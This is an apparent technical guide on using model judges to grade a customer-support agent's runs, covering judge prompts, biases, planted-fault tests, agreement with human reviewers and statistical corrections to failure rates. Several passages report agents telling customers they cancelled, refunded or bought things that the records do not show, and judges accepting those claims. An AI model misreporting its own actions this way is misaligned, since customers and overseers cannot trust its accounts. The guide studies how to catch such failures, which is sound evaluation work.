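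A judge's explanation doesn't prove that it checked anything. In one of Mohammadi's runs, the agent told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription, although no step mentioned one. The judge went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure and reported 92% confidence. The judge missed 41 invented promises, including 11 that it named and accepted. It is safer to require the judge to cite the step number or changed record behind each conclusion, because a program can then check that the step exists and contains what the judge claims.

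The judge should also be able to answer "cannot tell". Chong and colleagues' prompt has no such option and treats an empty trace as a task the agent didn't complete. In live work, a logging fault would then make many runs look like agent failures. If the support judge answers "cannot tell" for 2% of runs, that is 1,000 runs a week. The company should not drop these runs, since they may fail more often than the rest. It can make them a separate stratum and have people with access to the full records grade a random sample.

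Here is a short prompt for the request about the agent's statements:

```
You are checking one run by a customer-support agent.

Criterion: the records must support everything the agent
told the customer.

Below are the customer's request, the policy in force that day,
every tool call with its result, the list of changed records,
and the agent's messages to the customer.

The agent's messages and notes are not evidence.

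1. List everything the agent told the customer it had done
   or would do.
2. Next to each item, write the step number or changed record
   that confirms it. If nothing does, write NONE.
3. Then write PASS, FAIL or CANNOT TELL. Use CANNOT TELL only
   if a record you need is missing, and name that record.
```

For the kettle run, the judge should list the refund and the return label, find the refund at step 4, and write NONE next to the label. The verdict should be FAIL if the material includes a complete record of sent emails, and CANNOT TELL if it doesn't.

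### Several votes or several models

A judge may grade the same run differently each time, so many teams collect several verdicts and take the majority. If the verdicts were independent, taking the majority of three would raise the support judge's detection rate from 85% to 94% and cut its false alarm rate from 5% to 0.7%.

In practice, the votes tend to share the same mistakes. When Mohammadi took the majority of three votes, the time per run tripled from about 10 to 30 seconds with no measurable gain. The majority missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases none of the three votes had flagged the run. Flagging a run when any vote flagged it would have caught 36% of the promises instead of 16%, but would have raised false alarms from 1% to 2% of clean runs. That increase matters for an agent that rarely fails, because nearly all of its runs are clean and could be flagged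 by mistake.

Votes from different models seem more likely to differ, but they can still overlap. Except for GPT-5.4, which was unusually strict, the judges that Jang and colleagues tested had kappas of 0.67 to 0.79 with people and 0.74 to 0.90 with each other. Models that agree with each other more than with people probably share some errors. A second model may still be worth its cost for choosing which runs people review, because when two judges disagree, at least one is wrong.

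### Biases that affect single grades

Much of the research on judge bias concerns judges that pick the better of two answers. The support company grades one run at a time, so the judge can't favour whichever answer comes first. Most other biases can still affect its grades.

**A judge can mistake the agent's explanations for facts.** A trace contains both. In one case from *AgentRewardBench*, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. In another, a user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put the box in the basket, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

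In the most direct recent measurement, Mohammadi's judge detected 18% of invented promises. Detection depended on the wording, and one of the test's four invented sentences raised the overall rate. The judge flagged that sentence, an apology with a voucher, all 8 times it occurred, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs. These results come from one small model, so a company should repeat the test with its own judge by adding a false sentence to the reply of a good run.

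One remedy is to leave the agent's private reasoning out of the material. In the phone-agent study, including it improved GPT-5-mini's accuracy by only about 1.6 points, so removing it sacrifices little accuracy. Another is to ask separately about the statements, as in the example prompt. *AgentLTL* (2026) similarly asks a judge whether the trace supports every factual claim in the answer. The judge accepted 6.4% of 1,917 answers, while an automatic check of whether answers were grounded in the trace accepted 20.9%. The two agreed on only 77.6% of answers, which implies that about six in ten of those the judge accepted had failed the automatic check. This conflicts with *AgentLTL*'s conclusion that the judge required everything the automatic check did and more. Such a question therefore needs testing against human grades like any other.

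A model judge can fail to notice that an agent passed a wrong argument to a tool or called a made-up tool. *Arguments* are the values the agent passes to a tool, such as an order number or an amount. A wrong value takes up little space in a long trace and looks much like a right one. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026), which presents an open-source package for testing judges, calls the first failure "argument blindness" and the second "hallucination blindness".

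KC defines tests for both but publishes no results for agent traces. Mohammadi has results for arguments. In 50 of Mohammadi's runs, the agent looked up the policy for a product code that didn't exist. The judge flagged all 50 when told to check each step and 32 when asked only about the reply. It misidentified the problem in 35 of the 50, describing it as a wrong tool.

A program is better suited to much of this work. Mohammadi's rule checker caught all 50 invented product codes at no cost, by checking whether each value had appeared earlier in the run. A similar program can compare every tool name with the list of tools that exist. The judge should have that list too, as in *Counsel*. The judge can then be used to find values that are valid but wrong, such as $64 for a $38 kettle.

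**Preferring its own or related models.** A judge may favour text that resembles its own, and it may share the agent's misunderstandings. If the agent misreads the refund policy, a judge built on the same model could misread it the same way and miss the error.

Recent evidence on whether models favour their own output is mixed. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested recent models on tasks from its own work and found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. Jang and colleagues found no such preference when models graded runs against a rubric. Their standard judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, comes from the same company as two of the agents they tested. When Gemini 3 Flash regraded 511 runs by those two agents, its pass rate was on average 3 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4 Mini's. On runs by Claude Opus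 4.6, Gemini passed 35.2% and GPT-5.4 Mini passed 39.1%, so Gemini wasn't simply the more lenient judge. Opus graded its own runs more strictly than any other judge did except GPT-5.4.

The difference may come from the task, because answering "Did the agent place the order?" depends less on taste than answering "Which report is better?". That is a reason to write concrete criteria, though the two studies differ in too many other ways to show that the task caused the difference.

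To test for this bias, the company can have people and the judge grade the same runs by agents from different model families, then check whether the judge is more lenient than people towards agents from its own family. *AgentLTL* avoids the problem by using a judge model that differs from every agent it evaluates. But an unrelated judge doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between agents. On one set of tasks in *AgentRewardBench*, a GPT-4o judge overstated the success rate of the GPT-4o agent by 8 percentage points and that of an unrelated Qwen agent by 19.

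**Length.** A longer answer can look more thorough, and a longer trace can look more careful. KC tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on pairs in which one answer was a copy of the other with some sentences repeated. In small samples of 40 judgements per language, the model chose the padded copy 3 times in English and 10 times in Hindi.

To test whether padding changes the judge's verdicts on single runs, the company can add a few repeated lookups to both good and failed runs. The verdicts should stay the same. If padding helps failed runs pass, the company can collapse repeated steps before giving the run to the judge, and measure the judge's agreement with human reviewers separately for short and long runs.

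### Order and length in comparisons

The company might also want the judge to compare two versions of the agent on the same prepared task. A judge may lean towards the first or the second answer regardless of what they contain. The company can test for this bias by presenting every pair in both orders.

KC's results show that a small average bias can hide unreliable verdicts. In English, the small model picked the better answer only 7 percentage points more often when that answer came first, because many of its inconsistencies cancelled out in the average. It gave the same verdict in both orders for just 63% of pairs. In Swahili, it did so for only 48%, so a company that serves customers in several languages should test its judge in each of them. The usual remedy for inconsistency is to accept a preference only if the judge gives it in both orders and otherwise call the pair a tie, or to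 average the judge's confidence over both orders.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats biases from order, length and model family as one problem. Suppose the judge is 80% confident that the much longer of two answers is better, but people prefer the longer answer only 60% of the time. The judge's confidence is 20 points too high for this group of pairs. The method uses human preferences to find such groups and adjusts the judge's confidence until it matches the human rate in each group. It also receives a numerical representation of the two answers' text, so it can look for groups that nobody has named.

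On five collections of human preferences, the correction reduced this kind of error by a median of about 64% for order, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best of the other methods, which included swapping the order and controlling for length, reduced it by 36%, 22% and 31%. The correction also raised the judge's accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average. Specifying which groups to look for reduced the errors further.

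The correction needs human labels and worked best on the larger collections, which contain tens of thousands of pairs. On one of the two smallest collections, swapping the order of the answers reduced order bias more than the correction did, unless the correction also received the order as a named group. The study covers only pairs and leaves grades for single answers to future work.

### Testing a judge with planted faults

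A company can test which flaws its judge detects without waiting for real failures. It takes a run that a human reviewer has passed, adds a known flaw and has the judge grade both versions. Since the company knows what it changed, it doesn't need a new human grade for each altered run.

*BabelJudge* defines nine kinds of damage. The examples here apply them to a correct version of the kettle run, in which the agent checks for the photo and refunds $38.

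| Damage | Example |
|---|---|
| Change an argument | The agent refunds $83 |
| Swap a tool for another in the trace | The agent looks up the order again instead of the policy |
| Insert a made-up tool | The agent calls a "warranty scanner" that doesn't exist |
| Remove a required argument | The refund call has no order number |
| Add a meaningless argument | The refund call includes "colour: blue" |
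| Drop a step in the middle | The check for the photo disappears |
| Alter a tool's result | The order lookup shows the kettle at $83 |
| Cut the run off halfway | The agent reads the policy and stops |
| Repeat steps | The agent looks up the order four times |

In these tests from KC, the judge compares the original trace with the damaged one, in both orders, and should prefer the original. To test a judge that grades single runs, the company must first decide which damaged versions fail its rubric. A run with a repeated lookup is clumsier than the original, but the customer still gets the right refund, so the judge should pass it. Harmless changes like this also show whether the judge fails runs just for being unusual.

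Editing the stored text can leave clues that a real failure wouldn't. If someone changes the refund to $83 but the next line still reads "refund of $38 accepted", the judge may notice the contradiction instead of the wrong amount. Mohammadi avoided most of these clues by rerunning the edited tool calls in a fresh copy of the simulated support desk, so that every result was genuine. Some clues remained, as in 75 runs where the agent refunded the wrong amount but its reply still stated the right one. When a real model drove the agent, all 20 of its refund replies stated the amount it had refunded.

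The result to look at is how much the damage changes the judge's behaviour:

$$\Delta = \text{share of damaged runs flagged} - \text{share of their originals flagged}.$$

Mohammadi calls this *paired discrimination*. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that judges damaged and clean runs alike scores 0. Looking only at the damaged runs can be misleading. In Mohammadi's test, a smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, flagged 99% of the damaged runs but also every clean one, so its paired discrimination was about zero.

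The company should report the score separately for each kind of damage. The step-checking judge's overall score of 0.83 combines a perfect 1.00 on faults that left the reply unchanged with 0.18 on invented promises. An average like this depends on how many faults of each kind the tester planted.

Real failures can be harder to spot than planted ones. Mohammadi also let a model drive the agent for 60 runs, and an automatic check found that 13 had failed. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of them, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted runs that stopped early. In the 7 it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then replied as if the matter were settled. The planted faults didn't include this pattern. When reviewers find a new kind of failure in live traffic, the company can add it to the planted faults. The company still needs real runs graded by people to learn what share of real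 failures the judge detects.

A fixed set of damaged and original runs can also show when the judge itself has changed. After an update to the software that ran the model, Mohammadi's reply-only judge changed its verdict on 111 of 400 runs, even though the model and prompt were the same. The step-checking judge changed its verdict on only 8. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, prompt or software, before comparing new verdicts with earlier ones.

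## Measuring how well the judge agrees with human experts

The company compares the judge's verdicts with human grades of the same runs to find out how far it can rely on the judge. The runs with both kinds of grade form the *calibration set*.

### Building the calibration set

The calibration set should be a random sample of live traffic. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* criticises the common shortcut of collecting expert ratings for convenient examples, finding high agreement and then relying on the model alone. Those examples may be much easier to grade than live runs. Mohammadi's test showed that planted faults have the same weakness.

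Reviewers should grade these runs before they see the judge's verdicts. If the company samples some kinds of run more heavily than others, it has to weight the counts to account for each run's chance of selection.

A judge must be tested on different runs from those used to write its prompt. Whoever writes the prompt adds a few graded runs as examples and changes the wording until the judge's verdicts match the human grades, so good agreement on those runs is expected. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, split 117 traces into two halves and took the examples for their judges' prompts from the first half only. Most of the judges did about as well on the second half. But for the judge that assessed the quality of the agent's plan, the share of flags that matched a human-annotated error fell from 68% on the first half to 37% on the second. Part of that drop may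 be due to chance, because each half contained fewer than 20 errors of that type.

Even a separate test set can gradually become less reliable if the team keeps rewriting the prompt and retesting it on the same runs. The support company has 600 new reviews every week, so it can use fresh runs for the final test.

It is hard to get enough failed runs to measure the judge's detection rate. A random sample of 600 contains about 583 good runs, which is plenty for measuring the false alarm rate, but only about 17 failed ones. If the judge flags 14 of those 17, its estimated detection rate is 82%, with a 95% interval from 59% to 94%. If it flagged 85 of 100 failed runs, the interval would be 77% to 91%. At the support agent's failure rate, finding 100 failed runs means reviewing about 3,500 randomly chosen runs, which takes six weeks.

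A third of flagged runs have failed, so reviewing them is a fast way to collect failures. It can't show how many failures the judge misses, though, because the judge flagged all of these. If the company reviews 212 flagged and 388 unflagged runs, reviewers will find about two failures among the unflagged ones, and each represents about 120 failures that the judge missed. The estimated detection rate would be 91% if they found one, 83% if they found two and 77% if they found three.

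Oversampling risky kinds of run works better, because the company picks the runs without looking at the judge's verdict. Reviewing 200 runs of each kind a week yields about 60 failed runs, of which 40 are account closings and only 4 are routine runs. The company would soon know the judge's detection rate for account closings but would need months to learn it for routine runs. Failures that customers complained about can serve as a separate test, but they shouldn't go into the main estimate, because failures that customers notice may also be easier for the judge to detect.

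### The two-by-two table

Comparing each verdict with the human grade gives four counts. For a full week of the support agent's runs, they would be:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human fails | 1,207 | 213 | 1,420 |
| Human passes | 2,429 | 46,151 | 48,580 |
| Total | 3,636 | 46,364 | 50,000 |

All the usual measures of a judge come from these counts. The last column applies them to a useless judge that passes every run.

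| Measure | Calculation | Support judge | Judge that passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 1,207 / 1,420 | 85% | 0% |
| False alarm rate | 2,429 / 48,580 | 5% | 0% |
| Precision (share of flagged runs that failed) | 1,207 / 3,636 | 33% | undefined |
| Youden's J | detection rate − false alarm rate | 0.80 | 0 |
| Agreement | (1,207 + 46,151) / 50,000 | 94.7% | 97.2% |
| Cohen's kappa | agreement corrected for chance | 0.46 | 0 |

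The useless judge agrees with people more often than the real one does, because good runs are so common that the real judge raises more false alarms (2,429) than it catches failures (1,207). Raw agreement is therefore a poor way to choose a judge for an agent that rarely fails. *Youden's J* avoids this problem because it is 0 for any judge that flags good and failed runs at the same rate, and 1 for a perfect judge.

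Papers differ in which result they call "positive", so readers need to check this before comparing published figures. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) uses the term when the behaviour under study is present. If that behaviour is failure, the support judge has a *sensitivity* (the share of positives it recognises) of 85%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses "positive" for a correct answer, which would give the same judge a sensitivity of 95%.

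Precision changes even more, from 33% to 99.5%, if a paper treats success as positive, because 99.5% of the runs that the support judge passes are good. The judge that passes everything would score 97.2% on that measure. *AgentRewardBench* also calculates precision on passes, so its best judge's 70% isn't comparable to the 33% here. Youden's J is the same under both conventions.

### Estimating a rate and choosing runs to review

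To estimate a failure rate from the judge's verdicts, the company needs both the detection rate $d$ and the false alarm rate $f$. If the true failure rate is $x$, the judge flags a share

$$y = d\,x + f(1-x) = f + (d-f)\,x = f + Jx.$$

When the true failure rate is 2.84%, the support judge flags 7.27% of runs, more than two and a half times as many as actually fail. *Balanced Accuracy* points out that the formula also shrinks differences, so a difference of $\Delta x$ in the true rate produces a difference of only $J\,\Delta x$ in the share of runs flagged. If the support agent's failure rate rose by half, or 1.42 points, the share flagged would rise by 1.14 points.

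*Balanced Accuracy* concludes that a higher J gives stronger and more reliable signals when comparing models. The signal is stronger but not always more reliable, because reliability also depends on how much the flags vary by chance, and false alarms add a lot of that variation when failures are rare. A more cautious judge might detect 60% of failures with a false alarm rate of 1%. Its J is only 0.59, so the same deterioration would raise its flagged share by 0.84 points. In a sample of 1,000 runs, however, the standard error of that share is 0.51 points, compared with 0.82 for the original judge. The rise is therefore 1.6 standard errors for the cautious judge and 1.4 for the original.

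The support company's judge reads all 50,000 runs, so chance affects the flagged share much less than a change in the judge's behaviour would. If the judge's false alarm rate rose from 5% to 6%, the flagged share would increase by nearly one percentage point, and the company could easily mistake this for the agent getting worse.

J also depends on which model's work the judge grades. Fiedler had Gemma 4 31B judge two other models' answers to biology questions. J was 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5's. On maths questions, J was almost the same for both, at 0.64 and 0.67. The gap in biology probably isn't due to the judge and Gemma 3 being from the same model family, because an unrelated judge, Mistral Large, showed a similar gap (0.09 and 0.38). A company therefore can't take J from another team's test, or assume that it will stay the same when the agent's model changes.

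Precision and the detection rate are the useful numbers for choosing runs to review. Precision determines how many reviews it takes to find a failure, and the detection rate determines how many failures reviewers never see. Even with a precision of 33%, reviewers find failures in flagged runs about 12 times as often as in random ones.

Precision, like kappa, depends on how common failures are. If the support judge has the same detection and false alarm rates for every kind of run, its results would be:

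| Kind of run | Failure rate | Precision | Kappa | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 2% | 26% | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Money-moving | 8% | 60% | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Account-closing | 20% | 81% | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| All | 2.84% | 33% | 0.46 | 0.80 |

On a test set in which half the runs fail, the same judge would have a precision of 94% and a kappa of 0.80. Many published judge tests use such a mix, so their figures would be much lower on live traffic even if the judge worked just as well.

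### Evidence from agent runs

*OSWorld-Pro* (September 2026) has the most detailed recent comparison, covering 305 long computer tasks. For each step of a run, annotators recorded which subgoal the step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step made progress towards it or completed it. This took 5 to 20 hours per task. A second person labelled each run independently, which shows how well a human would do as the judge.

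The scores in the table are *macro-F1*. F1 combines precision and detection rate into one number, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers, so the rarer answer counts as much as the common one. The judge is GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort.

| Question about each step | Judge | Second human | Kappa between humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it target? | 97.0 | 98.4 | 0.99 |
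| Is the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 | 0.85 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 | 0.87 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 | 0.94 |

The judge was almost as good as a person at recognising finished work but much worse at recognising impossible tasks. People marked 15.3% of steps as aimed at something infeasible, while the judge marked 5.1%. The judge's feasibility score was 61.9, which is closer to the score of about 46 it would get by calling everything feasible than to the human score. The same model did better with reasoning turned off, marking 9.7% of steps infeasible and scoring 67.5.

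*OSWorld-Pro* suggests that feasibility is more subjective, since a menu option can seem missing until someone opens the right submenu. Subjectivity can only be part of the reason, because two people working separately still reached a kappa of 0.85.

This weakness doesn't show in the overall result. On whether each subgoal had been completed by the end of the run, the judge matched the human label 94.1% of the time, and a second human matched it 95.6% of the time. The smallest model in the same family matched it 91.2% of the time and cost $15 for all the runs instead of $250. The support company should likewise measure its judge separately on each criterion, because a judge that can reliably tell whether a refund went out may still be bad at deciding whether the policy allowed it.

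Jia and colleagues, most of them at the data company Snowflake, measured how many individual errors judges could find. Experts had annotated 570 errors in 117 traces from a web research agent. The team used six specialised judges, each with its own question, such as whether the tool calls were valid or whether the agent had followed its plan. On the 59 traces held back for testing, the six together caught 267 of 281 errors (95%), while a single general judge caught 154 (55%). The gap was widest for low-impact errors, where the specialised judges caught 81% and the general judge at most 30%. The specialised prompts contained an example or two from the other half of the traces, which may account for some of the difference.

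The 95% figure depends on who decides whether a judge's comment matches an annotated error. People decided this for the main results. When a model did the matching more strictly, the detection rate of the judge for tool calls fell from 96.9% to 78.6%, with the same prompt.

The specialised judges also raised many flags that matched no annotated error, and their precision ranged from 37% to 88%. Jia and colleagues checked some of the unmatched flags and found real errors that the experts had missed, so the true precision is higher. The support company's judge will also catch errors that its reviewers miss, so the company may want them to recheck runs where they disagreed with the judge. They should also recheck some runs where they agreed with it, because if they recheck only disagreements, every grade they change will improve the judge's results.

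The efficiency judge shows why a company needs more than one measure. It caught 93% of the relevant errors and gave nearly the same scores when run five times (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.93). Yet on a three-level scale, its score matched the human one for only 36% of traces, the lowest figure among the six judges. Jia and colleagues suspect that it also deducted points for errors unrelated to efficiency. A company could use this judge to find possible errors, but its scores would be a poor basis for estimating a failure rate.

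Two judges also scored 17 traces from an agent that Snowflake's customers use. One matched the human scores on 13 traces and the other on 15. Thirteen of 17 is 76%, with a 95% interval of 53% to 90%, so a test this small can rule out only a very bad judge.

### Evidence from fields that need expert judgment

Whether an agent refunded the right amount is a matter of record. Many other qualities depend on expert opinion, and there a judge's results vary widely from one question to the next. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, collected ratings of 200 conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. Three communication experts, a group of crowdworkers and several models rated them on a total of 21 dimensions. Agreement is given as weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements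 more than small ones:

| Who is compared | Lowest dimension | Median | Highest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the experts | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

The model tended to agree with the experts on the dimensions where the experts agreed with each other. Across the 21 dimensions, the correlation between the model-expert kappas and the expert-expert kappas was 0.67, compared with 0.17 for crowdworkers. Experts agreed well on things they could point to in the text, such as practical advice (0.77), and poorly on whether a reply conveyed an understanding of the other person's feelings (0.29).

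The comparison slightly favours the model. Kumar and colleagues compared the model's ratings with the median of the three experts' ratings, which is less noisy than any one expert's, but compared the experts with each other in pairs. The medians of 0.58 and 0.60 therefore don't show that the model rated better than an individual expert.

Models did much worse in a field where experts struggle to agree. For *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had ten researchers score 135 model-written proposals for AI safety research, discuss their scores with a partner and revise them. *TASTE* then kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale with strong confidence. It estimated that other researchers would pick the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, narrowly above chance, and every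 other model's result was consistent with guessing.

With 92 pairs, the 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test can't rank models with similar scores. The 77% also describes only the clearest cases. Before the discussions, researchers who had rated the same proposals agreed on 53% of comparisons, barely above chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% among strongly confident judgments but 49% across all confidence levels, so discussion didn't help with the less confident ones.

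A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave neither the researchers nor the models enough to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, and the models used few tokens and had no web search. Some evidence supports the objection about the models, since Fable 5 improved from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the highest. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions in the rubric not to. Removing that question from the prompt raised their accuracy by 17 points, but only 18 pairs were suitable for this test.

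### When human grades are wrong or experts disagree

Some of a judge's apparent errors are actually errors in the human grades, and this effect is larger when failures are rare. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of failed runs and wrongly fails 1% of good ones. Because there are so many more good runs, about 28% of the runs this reviewer fails are actually good. Measured against these grades, a perfect judge would appear to detect only 72% of failures. The support judge would appear to detect 63% instead of 85%, provided its errors are unrelated to the reviewer's.

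A second independent reviewer can remove most of this distortion. If the company counts a run as failed only when both reviewers fail it, fewer than 1% of the counted failures will actually be good runs, and the judge's measured detection rate will be close to 85%. This rule would miss about a fifth of the real failures, though, so the company shouldn't use it to compute the failure rate.

Disagreement over what counts as good is harder to fix, because a third opinion may only add another view. The way reviewers are asked to judge the work can add to the disagreement. *JudgmentBench*, from Snorkel AI, which sells data and evaluation services, had the same experts score work against a rubric and also choose the better of two pieces. Their choices matched the intended quality much more reliably than their scores did, and the same was true of model graders. A company can't calculate a failure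 rate from choices between pairs, but the result is still a reason to keep rubric questions concrete.

One argument for treating human agreement as a ceiling for judges is that the failure rate is defined by what qualified humans would decide. If two experts reach opposite verdicts on a third of the runs, a judge that agrees with one of them on those runs must disagree with the other. Kumar and colleagues' results fit this view, since the model was least reliable on roughly the same dimensions as the experts were. On questions such as whether an apology was warm enough, no further fact could prove the experts wrong.

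But a judge can match the reviewers' majority verdict more often than two reviewers agree with each other. If three reviewers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, any two of them agree on 82% of runs, while their majority verdict is right 97% of the time. A judge that is right 95% of the time would match that majority on 92% of runs, and a fourth reviewer who is right 90% of the time would match it on 88%. The company should therefore compare both the judge and an extra reviewer with the majority verdict. If the judge does at least as well as the extra reviewer, the next improvement probably has to come from a clearer rubric.

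A model can also beat the experts on tasks where the outcome can eventually be checked. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and learn from them, and scored them by results instead of by agreement with people. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing power to match the score of the best human attempt on each task (a factor of 2.3, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Designing experiments is a different skill from choosing between proposals, so this doesn't contradict the poor results in *TASTE*. It does mean that a model could lose marks on a test based on agreement for being right when the experts were wrong.

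For the support agent, the answer depends on the criterion. The company's records show whether the refund was $38 or $64 and whether a return label went out, and they should take precedence over both the reviewers and the judge. Whether the agent explained a refusal clearly is a matter of opinion, so the company can only check whether the judge agrees with its reviewers as well as the reviewers agree with each other.

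## Correcting the judge's failure rate with human grades

The support company's judge flags 7.27% of the week's runs, but only 2.84% failed. Having the judge grade more runs wouldn't close the gap, because it comes from the judge's mistakes, not from chance. The judge's false alarms and missed failures would cancel out only if 25% of runs failed.

Human grades can correct the failure rate estimated from the judge's grades. The judge grades every run, and people grade a random sample of 600, the calibration set. Statisticians call this design *two-stage sampling*. Several methods combine the two sets of grades into one estimate, but for an agent that rarely fails, some of them are less precise than using the human grades alone.

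### Solving for the failure rate

If a share $x$ of runs has failed, a judge with detection rate $d$ and false alarm rate $f$ flags a share $y = f + (d-f)x$. Solving for $x$ gives

$$x = \frac{y-f}{d-f} = \frac{0.0727-0.05}{0.85-0.05} = 2.84\%.$$

This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for model judges. The paper counts a correct answer as "positive", so its specificity is this report's detection rate, and one minus its sensitivity is the false alarm rate.

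The company doesn't know $d$ and $f$ and has to estimate them from the 600 graded runs. A small error $e$ in the flagged share shifts the result by $e/J$, where $J = d-f$. The same error in $f$ shifts it by $-(1-x)e/J$, and in $d$ by $-xe/J$. The three errors are independent, so their variances add up:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{y(1-y)}{N} + \frac{(1-x)^2 f(1-f)}{n_{\text{good}}} + \frac{x^2 d(1-d)}{n_{\text{failed}}}\right].$$

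$N$ is the number of runs the judge has read, and the sample contains $n_{\text{good}}$ good runs and $n_{\text{failed}}$ failed runs. With about 583 good runs and 17 failed ones, the margin of error is ±2.2 percentage points, compared with ±1.33 from the 600 human grades alone.

About 91% of that variance comes from the false alarm rate, even though the company estimates it from 583 good runs. The detection rate is estimated from only 17 runs but contributes just 7%, because an error in it is multiplied by the small failure rate.

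### Adding the average difference

*Prediction-powered inference* doesn't need the judge's two error rates. It takes the judge's average over all runs and adds the average difference between the human and the judge on the graded ones. Let $H$ be the share of the sample that reviewers failed and $G$ the share of the sample that the judge flagged. The estimate is

$$\hat x = y + (H - G).$$

On average, $G$ equals $y$ and $H$ equals the true failure rate, so the judge's bias cancels out however bad the judge is. What matters is how much the differences vary. For a single run, human minus judge is +1 for a missed failure (0.43% of runs), −1 for a false alarm (4.86%) and 0 otherwise. The variance of this difference is

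$$0.0043 + 0.0486 - 0.0443^2 = 0.0509.$$

The judge graded all of the week's traffic, so $y$ has no sampling error for that week, and the margin is $1.96\sqrt{0.0509/600}$, or ±1.8 points. This is narrower than the Rogan–Gladen margin but wider than the margin from the human grades alone, whose variance per run is 0.0276.

### Giving the judge less weight

The remedy is to use only part of the judge's information. The tuned version, often called PPI++, starts from the human result and adjusts it by a fraction $\lambda$ of the judge's apparent surplus or shortfall:

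$$\hat x = H + \lambda\,(y - G).$$

Suppose the judge flagged 8% of the sample but 7.27% of all runs. The sample then probably contains slightly too many failures, and the formula lowers the human estimate a little. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the untuned version, and $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge. The most precise choice is the slope from a regression of human grades on the judge's verdicts:

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{covariance of human and judge}}{\text{variance of judge}} = \frac{J\,x(1-x)}{y(1-y)} \approx 0.33.$$

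For pass/fail verdicts, this slope is the failure rate among flagged runs minus the rate among unflagged ones. Here that is 33.2% minus 0.46%, or 32.7 points. Each excess flag in the sample should therefore lower the expected number of failures by about a third of a run, whereas the untuned version subtracts a whole run.

*Estimators*, the user guide to Merad and colleagues' GLIDE library, divides the slope by $1 + n/N$ because it averages the judge's verdicts over only the ungraded runs. Here, this division changes $\lambda$ by about 1%.

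With the best $\lambda$, the variance is

$$\frac{x(1-x)}{n}\,(1-R^2), \qquad R^2 = \frac{J^2\,x(1-x)}{y(1-y)},$$

where $R^2$ is the squared correlation between human and judge. The formula for $R^2$ comes from *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. For the support agent it is 0.26, so the margin shrinks to ±1.14.

That is also the margin from sampling flagged and unflagged runs in proportion to their numbers, because tuning has the same effect as weighting the two groups back to their true shares after the sample is drawn.

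### One sample under each method

Suppose reviewers fail 17 of the 600 runs, and the judge flagged 14 of those 17 and 29 of the 583 they passed. The table shows each method's estimate from this sample. The margins are those expected at the agent's true rates.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's flags, uncorrected | 7.27% | wrong by 4.4 points | – |
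| Human grades alone | 2.83% | ±1.33 | 600 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.97% | ±2.2 | about 210 |
| Prediction-powered, untuned | 2.94% | ±1.8 | about 325 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 2.87% | ±1.14 | about 810 |

The *effective sample size* is the number of grades that would give the same precision using human grades alone. The tuned method's 810 is the sum of the 600 human grades and Rogan–Gladen's 210. Rogan–Gladen uses the human grades only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores the most direct evidence in them, which is how many of the 600 runs failed. The tuned method in effect averages the human-graded failure rate in those runs with the Rogan–Gladen estimate, with weights of 74% and 26%.

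Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that the order of the three corrections holds generally. In large samples, the tuned method is at least as precise as the untuned one, which is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also showed that, for pass/fail grades, no other standard method using only the judge's verdicts and a random sample of human grades is more precise than the tuned one.

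### Why rare failures make two corrections worse than none

Suppose that by chance the 583 good runs in the sample include 35 false alarms instead of 29. A surplus this large occurs in roughly one week in six. The reviewers still find 17 failures, so the human estimate stays at 2.83%. But the judge's estimated false alarm rate rises to 6.0%, and Rogan–Gladen subtracts that from the 7.27% of all runs that the judge flagged. Its estimate falls from 2.97% to 1.7%. The untuned estimate falls to 1.9% and the tuned one to 2.6%.

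When failures are rare, most flags are false alarms. The Rogan–Gladen and untuned corrections both subtract a large number of false alarms to estimate a small number of failures, so a modest error in the amount subtracted is large relative to the number of failures. With only 100 graded runs, Rogan–Gladen would give a failure rate below zero about one time in nine.

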